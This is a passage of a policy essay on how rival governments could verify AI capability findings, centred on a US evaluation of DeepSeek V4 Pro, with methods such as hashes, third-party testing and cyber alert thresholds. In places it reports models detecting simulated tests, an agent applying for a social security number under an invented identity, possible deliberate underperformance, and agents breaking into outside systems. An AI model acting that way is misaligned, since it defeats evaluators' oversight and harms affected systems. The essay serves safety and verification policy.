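In other ways an AI model is harder to check than an explosion. A bomb's yield is fixed once it explodes, but a developer can alter a model after the test, run a different copy or train it on tasks like those in the test. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) notes that developers often change a model between outside testing and release. A checker therefore has to establish which version the testers ran.

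A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an exercise in which government testers from nine participants studied software agents. On 156 tasks in English, one model showed signs at least twice that it knew its surroundings were simulated, and another at least five times. One agent applied for a US social security number under an invented identity, and added that people should use such simulations responsibly.

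That agent may have done something harmful because it thought nothing was at stake, so the test could have made it look more dangerous than it is. A model that deliberately did badly would instead look less capable than it is. If V4 did this in CAISI's tests, its real lag would be shorter than eight months, and the Chinese government would have no reason to point this out if it wanted the US to relax.

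Testers can make the simulated tools more realistic or see whether the score changes when the task looks less like a test. If they have the weights, they can also retrain the model on a few solved examples. An unusually large jump in its score would suggest that the model already had the ability. None of these checks is conclusive, and Scher and Thiergart warn that it may be impossible to show that a sufficiently advanced model has done its best.

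### Five checks, from least to most access

| Check | What it proves | What it reveals | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun public tests on the same weights | Others can reproduce the scores | Nothing new | Computing time |
| Publish a hash of a private test, then the test | The evaluator did not change the test after seeing the results | The test, once the run is over | A new test each time |
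| Use tasks from both sides | The gap does not depend on one side's choice of tasks | What each side can test and worries about | Long talks about tasks and scoring |
| Ask a third country to test | Neither rival ran or marked the test | Private tasks and closed models, to the third country | A skilled institute that both sides trust |
| Test in a secure facility | A particular model got a particular score | Ideally, only the score | Years of development and mutual inspection |

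**Rerunning public tests.** If CAISI published a cryptographic hash of the V4 weights it ran, DeepSeek could confirm within minutes that they were the weights it had released. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single number in the file gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one.

The test would be cheap to repeat. At DeepSeek's list prices, one attempt at a hacking challenge would cost at most about $7 within CAISI's token limit, so one attempt at all 285 would cost at most about $2,000. A rerun that produced the same score would show that CAISI had reported V4's score correctly, but not that hacking challenges are a good measure of a country's AI.

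The rerun wouldn't match CAISI's results task by task. Seah and colleagues gave two models ten attempts at each of 79 Intercode hacking tasks. One model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 57% of the tasks, and the other model did so for 49%. Two laboratories should therefore compare total scores over several attempts. Five attempts were enough in this exercise, because more attempts hardly reduced the uncertainty.

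**Publishing a hash of a private test.** Before running a test, an evaluator can put the tasks, scoring program, settings and list of models in a file, add a long random string, and publish only the file's hash. The hash gives a rival's developers nothing to train on, and the random string prevents anyone from testing guesses about the file's contents. After the run, the evaluator publishes the file so that anyone can check that it matches the hash.

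A dated hash of its tests for V4 would have let outsiders confirm that CAISI fixed them in advance. But an evaluator could publish hashes of ten tests and later reveal only the test with the largest gap. To rule this out, the evaluator would have to number the hashes and promise to reveal all the tests by a certain date.

Developers can train on a test once its tasks are revealed. The evaluator can limit this by hashing each task separately and letting the rival choose a random sample to inspect. If 10 of 100 tasks are faulty and the rival inspects 20, it has about a 90% chance of finding at least one faulty task, while the other 80 tasks stay private.

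Each government could write half the tasks, exchange hashes of them beforehand, and reveal the tasks after the run. If the United States leads by 30 points on the American tasks but only 5 on the Chinese tasks, both sides will know that the gap depends heavily on who writes the test. If it leads by about 20 on both halves, neither side can blame the other's choice of tasks for the result.

The exercise Seah and colleagues describe shows how much work this takes even among friendly governments. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, and France supplied some from an existing benchmark. The participants translated about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 simulated tools into eight languages, and translation errors sometimes broke the tools. The participants also disagreed about what counted as harmful, for example whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name.

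In one evaluation, two AI models acted as judges and disagreed with human markers on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. One task required an agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classed it as harmless. Rival governments would do better to choose tasks that a simple program can mark, such as hacking challenges in which the model has to find a hidden code.

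A rival government could ask a third country to check a finding, and Singapore is the obvious candidate. It ran the main tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, using its own software, and sent the results to the other participants for marking. The two models behaved safely on 46% and 23% of tasks on average. The markers could check Singapore's judgments, but they couldn't tell from a transcript whether Singapore had run the right model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) makes a similar distinction by recording separately who designed the tests and who ran the models.

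That study found three published exercises by the international network of government testers, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025, and none since. The United States didn't take part in the third. No Chinese institute is among the named participants in any of them, although *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), the report on the multilingual tests in the second exercise, covers Mandarin and Cantonese. The exercises show that governments can test AI systems together, but they don't show whether rival governments can.

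The joint assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI doesn't show how a rival government could check a finding, because the two governments are allies. Singapore might be able to check findings for both the US and China, since it has good relations with each. But American companies would have to give it special access to their closed models, and it would have to convince both governments that it wouldn't pass on what it learned.

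The two sides could test a model in a secure facility, using a processor that can create a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that runs only approved code and hides its data even from the machine's owner. One side would load its model and the other its tasks, and both would receive the score. The processor would also sign a hash of the model, which an inspector could compare with the hash of the version in public use to check that the two are the same.

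Scher and Thiergart think the basic method is nearly ready and would take one to four years to develop. But when they wrote, the feature on Nvidia's H100 chips worked only on one chip at a time, and frontier models need many. Nvidia hadn't designed it to withstand advanced physical attacks, which a government could carry out on a machine in its own building. If existing chips turn out to have unfixable flaws, a trustworthy system could take several years longer.

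*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) examines more than 20 ways to check compliance with rules on AI, including sensors attached to chips and extra tests to detect faked results. Inspectors could replace some of this technology by watching the developer run the evaluations, though they might see things the developer wants to keep secret.

Even a perfect facility would test only the model a country brought to it, so a government could bring its second-best model and keep the best one secret. Scher and Thiergart suggest detecting such concealment through staff interviews, whistleblower protections and ordinary spying.

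### What China would need to reproduce the V4 Pro finding

| Part of the finding | What CAISI published | What Chinese testers would still need |
|---|---|---|
| V4 on five science and mathematics tests | Scores and general settings | Exact prompts, number of attempts and, for FrontierScience, the marking method |
| V4 on SWE-Bench Verified | Score, testing program and token limit | Exact prompt and number of attempts |
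| V4 on the hacking challenges | Estimated score, source of the challenges and token limit | A list of the challenges CAISI ran, with results |
| V4 on ARC-AGI-2 | Score and scoring rule | Help from the American foundation that holds the tasks |
| V4 on PortBench | Score and a short description | The test |
| American models' scores | Rounded percentages | Access to the models with their screening off |
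| The eight-month lag | Formula and weights | Results for 35 models on 16 benchmarks, task by task |

CAISI's report gives China enough information to roughly check V4's scores on six of the nine benchmarks: the science and mathematics tests and SWE-Bench Verified, where V4 is close to GPT-5.5. The other three, which are harder for China to check, supply most of the evidence that V4 is far behind.

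The hacking challenges are the best place to start, because the gap is large and the tasks are public. Chinese testers could run all 285 and get a measured score to compare with CAISI's estimate. Chance alone could make two complete runs differ by up to about eight points, so a score from 24% to 40% would be compatible with CAISI's 32%. A score of 45% would suggest that CAISI had underestimated V4, but V4 would still be 26 points behind GPT-5.5's reported score.

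They would also have to find out whether their setup was equivalent to CAISI's. OpenAI's gpt-oss could serve the same purpose as an explosion of known yield, because its weights are public and CAISI tested it in 2025. If both countries got the same score for gpt-oss on the same challenges but different scores for V4, the cause would probably be how one of them had set up V4. If their gpt-oss scores also differed, they would look for a more general difference, such as the prompt.

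The international exercise provides some evidence against the suspicion that CAISI's testing program or token limit put V4 at a disadvantage. Changing the prompt or removing one tool made no significant difference in that exercise, and neither of the two models tested gained much beyond 1 million tokens. But Seah and colleagues don't name the models, and newer ones may make better use of large token budgets, as GPT-5.3 Codex did in the Lyptus tests.

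China can't reproduce the American scores by itself. CAISI based the eight-month figure on V4's similarity to GPT-5, but its results table has no column for GPT-5. Chinese testers would need help from OpenAI or a third country to run that closed model.

A rival government could not reproduce the conversion to months from the published percentages. Suppose one model solves 75% of a benchmark and another solves 55%. If all the tasks are equally hard, the gap on CAISI's scale is about 156 points. Now suppose half the tasks are so easy that both models solve them all, and the rest are equally hard. The models then solve 50% and 10% of the hard half, and the gap is about 382 points. The published percentages would be the same in both cases, so a checker needs to know which tasks each model solved.

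A rival government would also need to know how CAISI applied a formula meant for right-or-wrong answers to PortBench, which gives partial credit. In May, CAISI promised to publish a fuller account of its method, which could explain this.

CAISI could make the finding much easier to check without revealing any private tasks. It could publish a hash of the weights, every model's results on every public task, and anonymous right-or-wrong results for the private ones. Chinese statisticians could then recalculate the lag and see how much it depends on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, though they would still have to trust CAISI's scores for the American models.

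### Whether joint testing helps a rival

Joint testing could teach a rival to build better models or to attack computers. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) rates joint evaluations as riskier than joint research on verification, largely because of elicitation, the methods testers use to get the best performance from a model. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" began as a way to get better answers, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. A government that shares its best elicitation methods may give away similar improvements.

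A good test of a dangerous skill also gives developers a score to aim for. Cyber tests may reveal what a government knows about weaknesses in its own networks, and foreign testers with access to a model or testing system could plant a back door. Chinese officials have as much reason to worry about this as American officials do.

Governments are often least willing to share the tests that would settle the most important disagreements. The usual proposal is to limit joint tests to less sensitive subjects, such as whether a model produces false or biased content. That would be fairly safe, but it wouldn't help anyone check the V4 finding, which depends mainly on hacking, programming and abstract puzzles.

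Some dangers are better suited to joint testing than others. Neither government benefits if the other's software agents ignore their instructions and break into outside systems, so the two could jointly test whether agents stay within set limits. They could also test attacks on security holes that companies have already fixed, which would teach an attacker little. For biological weapons, where the tasks may be dangerous, each side could keep its tasks secret and share only whether a model had passed an agreed threshold. The other side would then have to trust the result, unless the two shared a secure facility where it could be checked.

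Governments have shared small parts of a sensitive technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let one another's aircraft photograph their territory, but only with approved sensors at an agreed resolution. Two governments testing AI could likewise agree beforehand to exchange scores but not transcripts, since a transcript of a successful attack shows how to repeat it.

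Much of the basic method is already public. The international exercise used hacking tests and agents that CAISI had put online, and other governments ran them without American help. A Chinese institute could do the same, so rerunning public tests or publishing hashes would reveal very little. The objection is much stronger for elicitation, which means getting the most out of a model. The "best practices" that Bessent expects the two countries to exchange could include valuable advice on elicitation as well as harmless advice on calculating margins of error.

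## Using a finding in negotiations

In May 2026, on the sidelines of the presidents' meeting in Beijing, Bessent said the United States could hold AI talks with China because "we are in the lead" (CNBC, *U.S. can hold AI talks with China*, 2026). Two weeks earlier, CAISI had put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind. Even if both governments accepted that figure, it would help with only some of the topics they might discuss.

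### Five uses, and the evidence for each

Negotiators can use a technical finding to put a subject on the agenda, set a threshold for action, argue over who should concede, accuse the other side, or reassure it.

| Use | What the evidence has to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | A danger exists and could reach both countries | Software agents that break out of a test and attack outside systems |
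| Fixing a threshold | A model can do a particular dangerous thing, whatever other models can do | Completing a simulated attack on a company network |
| Arguing over concessions | What each side would lose without a deal | How far Chinese laboratories depend on American chips |
| Accusing | Who did what, and when | Records linking a company to disguised accounts |
| Reassuring | A limit on a government's own systems that its rival can check | Inspection of the procedure for approving a strike |

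A finding needs the least precision when it is used to set an agenda. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that concern about AI rose at high levels in both countries after Anthropic released Mythos in April. Neither government needed an estimate of the capability gap in months to see the danger. A government's findings about its own industry are especially useful for setting an agenda, because it has little reason to invent embarrassing ones. In October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested that the two countries discuss how to evaluate the risk of losing control of AI and how to test systems that behave differently when they recognise a test (*Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, China Daily, 2026).

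A threshold has to be based on an absolute level of capability, not on the lag between the two countries. If both had models that could shut down a power grid, the lag might be zero while the danger was at its greatest.

Either side can use an American lead in AI to argue for concessions. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* says that a longer lead would give the United States more leverage in international negotiations. But a Chinese negotiator can argue from the same lead that the United States should restrain itself first, because it has the more dangerous models.

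Evidence of what each side would lose without a deal, which no benchmark measures, is more useful. A US rule restricting Chinese companies' access to American chips in foreign data centres took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. If they are right, the Americans have something valuable to trade. China has leverage too. Its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures that week, and its suspended ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to resume in late November unless China extended the suspension, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as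 China’s best option to contain chip row*.

Accusations are about conduct, which capability tests can't establish. Anthropic said in September that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude linked to suspected distillation, and attributed them to developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot had told a Chinese newspaper in July that Kimi K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture. Both could be true, since a company can redesign its model and also train it on Claude's answers. K3's test scores fit either account. Accusations also hinder talks about incidents, because a government that expects to be accused will be slower to report its own mistakes.

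Reassurance is the hardest of the five to support with a test. The agreement on military decisions that Bessent described after Shenzhen is an example. A tester could measure how well a military model picks targets, but the score wouldn't show whether an officer has to approve the strike. And if a government shows that one model lacks a dangerous skill, its rival will still wonder whether undisclosed models have it.

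### Why rivals discount each other's claims

The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why governments fight when war harms both sides and they could instead agree on a division that reflects the likely result. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100, and each would lose 20 by fighting. If the first country has a 60% chance of winning, war is worth 40 to it and 20 to the other. Any deal that gives the first country between 40 and 80 leaves both better off than war would.

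Suppose the first country has secretly built a weapon that raises its chance of winning to 90%. War is then worth 70 to it, and it will refuse a deal worth 50 that it would otherwise have accepted. If it announces that it has the weapon, the other country may not believe it, because it would gain from the same announcement if it had none. Showing the weapon would prove the claim but might help the other country build a defence. Fearon concluded that private information can lead to war when governments have incentives to misrepresent it.

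Governments negotiating over AI, like governments negotiating under threat of war, have a reason to exaggerate their strength and can lose an advantage by proving it. American officials would like China to believe the US is far ahead, whether or not it is. They could prove a lead by demonstrating an unreleased model that breaks into Chinese software, but China would then fix the software.

Fearon also described a commitment problem, in which both sides know the facts but neither trusts the other to keep a deal once breaking it becomes advantageous. More accurate tests don't solve this unless they can also detect a breach. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Amodei sees the same problem in any broad agreement to slow AI development, where the incentive to defect could be enormous.

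In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much an unverifiable message can convey when lying carries no direct penalty. To apply their result to a claimed lead, suppose the true American lead is equally likely to be anything from zero to 12 months, and only the Americans know it. Chinese officials want to make the concession that suits the true lead, while American officials want the one that would suit a somewhat longer lead.

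If Chinese officials took exact figures at face value, the Americans would always add a little. The Chinese would learn to subtract it, the Americans would add more, and exact figures would soon mean nothing. Only rough statements can survive, and they get rougher as the two sides' interests diverge:

| How much longer the Americans want the lead to seem | The most that Chinese officials can learn |
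|---|---|
| Half a month | Whether the lead is under 2 months, 2 to 6 months, or over 6 months |
| 1 month | Whether it is under or over 4 months |
| 2 months | Whether it is under or over 2 months |
| 3 months or more | Nothing |

In the one-month case, Chinese officials who hear "under four months" act as if the lead were two months, the middle of that range. If they hear "over four months", they act as if it were eight. An American official who knows that the lead is exactly four months wants them to act as if it were five, which is halfway between two and eight, so she doesn't care which statement she makes. She prefers to say "under" if the lead is shorter and "over" if it is longer, so she tells the truth in both cases.

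This simple version leaves out that real officials meet repeatedly and have reputations to protect, so their statements may convey somewhat more. But Bessent's "we are in the lead" is probably about as precise as an unsupported claim can usefully be. A more specific claim, such as "eight months", is worth making to a Chinese official only if he can examine the evidence for it.

### What makes a claim hard to fake

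A claim is more believable if making it would hurt a liar more than someone telling the truth. In January the United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, but Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying it to protect the Chinese chip industry, according to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that works on risks from AI. Chinese laboratories were short of chips, so that instruction is better evidence of the government's commitment to self-sufficiency than speeches about it.

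However, a cost makes a claim more credible only if it is connected to that claim. The November chip rule costs American companies business, which shows that Washington is serious about slowing Chinese AI. But it is not evidence that the American lead is large, because a government that feared its lead was vanishing would have even more reason to impose the rule.

A public promise can also be credible if breaking it would embarrass the person who made it. On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". Nobody has announced what the guardrails would look like or when the two governments would negotiate them (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). Trump could do almost anything without breaking this promise, so Chinese officials can't rely on it much.

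The other way to make a claim believable is to let the listener check it, for example by rerunning a public test. Amodei wants every leading AI company to give outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees, which he describes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) as the key step for verifying any promise to slow down.

American evaluators at an American company would not be enough to reassure Beijing. But if they published an account of an embarrassing incident, Chinese officials would have good reason to believe it.

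### One lag, opposite policies

David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, argued for racing on the grounds that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts," as quoted by 80,000 Hours. Amodei accepts that the lead is limited and that American companies shouldn't slow down by more than their lead allows, but he still wants them to slow down. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

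Suppose the United States is eight months ahead of China and both advance at the same speed. If the United States then slows to half speed and China does not slow, China catches up after 16 months. In that time the United States makes eight months' worth of progress, so its own models are delayed by eight months. The sharpness of the slowdown changes how long China takes to catch up, but the total delay is always eight months, the size of the lead.

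The result changes if Chinese progress depends on American progress. Suppose China slows by half as much as the United States does, to three-quarters of its old speed. China then takes 32 months to catch up, and the same lead lets the United States delay by 16 months. So Sacks and Amodei can agree on the lag and still disagree about policy, because the delay also depends on how much China would slow down if the United States did.

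ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the US and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the Americans closely. Chinese laboratories learn from American models through distillation and copy methods that American companies have already shown to work. If American companies held back each new model for another six months, Chinese laboratories would have to wait six months longer to learn from it. On this view, a slowdown would threaten the American lead less than many people think.

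80,000 Hours similarly reports an estimate that China would be about 13 months behind on computing power alone. The two figures may not be independent, because both articles refer to work on distillation by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. Some newer evidence suggests that the dependence is real. The Business Times reports that Z.ai has delayed its next flagship model, partly because American safeguards against distillation have improved. But Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is trying to move to Huawei's chips. If it succeeds, American chip controls will matter less.

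Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that months are the wrong measure of the American advantage. He estimates that the United States has about nine times China's computing power, which would let it run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. 80,000 Hours puts the ratio at 16, so the number is uncertain, but either would be a large advantage. Parrack also considers risks to this advantage, including export controls failing or China pooling its computing power while American companies keep theirs separate.

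The best argument for Sacks's position is that AI is beginning to speed up its own development. If that continues, a country that falls a few months behind might never catch up, and a mistake about Chinese dependence would be irreversible. But the same process makes Amodei's worry more urgent, because companies would have less time to notice that they were losing control.

Both men's positions also suit interests close to them. 80,000 Hours notes that Sacks pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that every month counts. Amodei wants tighter chip controls, which would hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he supports international coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

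The Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" (quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). A Chinese official told that the American lead leaves room to slow down will probably also infer that the Americans intend to keep that lead.

### Whether to talk at all

Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, argues that the talks would be worthwhile even if they produced no agreement. She told an Asia Society event in July that talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going", including its successes and failures. Without the talks, she said, the United States would be less able to understand China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them.

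Chinese officials can read this too. They will prepare their delegates carefully, and they can use the meetings to study the Americans. CAISI can also learn a good deal about Chinese models by downloading them, but it can't learn officials' opinions that way. A delegation's questions, the incidents it worries about and the people it sends can still be informative, and these are harder to script than a speech.

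Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave another reason at the October event that China Daily covered, saying that official talks give Chinese participants a "green light from the top" to discuss the subject at all. For the longer term, IFP recommends that the US government use the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. The two governments may not want such an agreement now, but if they suddenly did, they couldn't build the means to verify it in a week.

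Critics worry that Beijing will gain knowledge. As with joint testing, this is a strong reason not to hand over test environments or elicitation methods. It is a much weaker reason to reject Sheehan's proposed exchange on building sandboxes, the sealed environments that keep a model from reaching outside systems, because Americans are also safer if a Chinese laboratory's agents stay inside their sandbox.

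The other worry is that the talks give Beijing legitimacy. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) argues that Beijing gains diplomatically from its AI initiatives even when its participation is mostly for show. If other countries adopt Chinese standards, Chinese companies will find it easier to sell their models abroad and American companies will face higher costs. An opponent of the bilateral talks could add that every summit presents China as an equal partner in managing AI, even though it trails in the technology.

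But Wong and Fedasiuk are writing about the United Nations and similar forums, and they conclude from their evidence that the United States should take part so that Beijing doesn't write the rules alone. A private channel for reporting incidents would also give China far less prestige than a world conference.

James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, does not object to talks, but he said at the Brookings event that arms control was not a suitable framework for them. He said the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need. He thinks standards, principles and guidelines are more realistic. Capability evaluations could eventually supply some of the data, but only if both governments accept how the testers produced it.

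### A hypothetical case: a cyber threshold for alerts

Public statements have not yet specified an alert threshold, named staff or described a response procedure for the planned incident channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article also describes Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

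Suppose an American delegation wants to fill part of this gap with a threshold for cyber capability. It proposes that a government alert the other within 24 hours if a model above the threshold escapes its operators' control and enters the other country's computer systems. Neither government is publicly known to have proposed such a rule.

The delegation needs to base its rule on a task that matters in itself. A rule covering every model within eight months of the frontier would stop covering models as the frontier advanced, even though they remained exactly as dangerous as before. The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network that UK AISI and CAISI used to test Kimi K3, is a good candidate because a program can record whether the model completed all 32 steps.

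One success could be luck, so the delegation proposes 20 attempts, with at least three successes needed to pass. A model with a true success rate of 30% would then pass about 96% of the time, and one with a rate of 5% would pass about 8% of the time. K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, it would pass about a third of the time, so the governments would need a rule for borderline models, such as a second round of tests. At the prices UK AISI reported, 20 attempts would cost about $1,700 with Opus 4.6 and $24 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

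**Deciding what to disclose.** The delegation can safely share the pass mark, the token limit and a general description of the network, but it should withhold the transcripts and the network itself. It would also have to consult Britain, since UK AISI uses the same test.

The US government's most persuasive disclosure would be which American models pass the rule's threshold. The strongest unnamed models in the July report would pass it easily, so the rule would cover American companies before most Chinese ones, and a proposal is easier to believe when it burdens the side making it.

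The delegation should also apply its rule to known incidents before the Chinese do. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an American company. In June, according to EconoTimes, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics, though the company found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. The rule would not have required an alert to China in either case, because neither incident involved Chinese systems. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask what the rule is for. The Americans could answer by extending the rule to any outside system, but they would then have to report more of their own companies' failures.

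Chinese officials may well object that two allied governments designed the test, or that a Chinese developer can't monitor a model that anyone can download. The US delegation could answer the first objection by accepting an equivalent Chinese test, and the second by limiting the monitoring duty to models that a country's own companies or agencies run.

A harder objection is that an alert would reveal to Washington that a Chinese laboratory had a powerful model, perhaps an unreleased one, and had lost control of it. American officials could then use the alert to justify new chip restrictions. They imposed some just before the Shenzhen summit, so China would have little reason to trust a promise not to do this.

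The delegation would do better to ask for less information. An alert could describe only the affected systems and what the sender was doing to stop the attack, leaving out the developer, the model and its test scores. According to Kumari, Amodei says an agreement with China needs either strong verification or stakes low enough that a breach wouldn't give one side a decisive military advantage. An agreement to send these alerts would meet the second condition, because if China failed to send one, the United States would be no worse off than it is without a channel.

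If Chinese negotiators still refuse a capability threshold, the delegation could drop it and define incidents only by what happened. Chan recommends starting with "selective sharing", in which the two sides exchange limited information and discuss incidents that are already public. The two sides could begin with the Hugging Face attack and each write down whether, when and how they would have wanted to be told about it.

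Even without a threshold, an alert would have to be believable, because a government that had deliberately launched an attack might also claim it was an accident. The sender should include details that help the other side stop the attack, such as the internet addresses the agents are using and the time they started. The receiver can check these against its own records and block the traffic. A deliberate attacker would be much less willing to provide them.

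The governments would also need named officers on duty at all hours, with interpreters and the authority to contact AI companies. They can arrange this without agreeing on any test scores, and they can test the arrangement with monthly practice calls.
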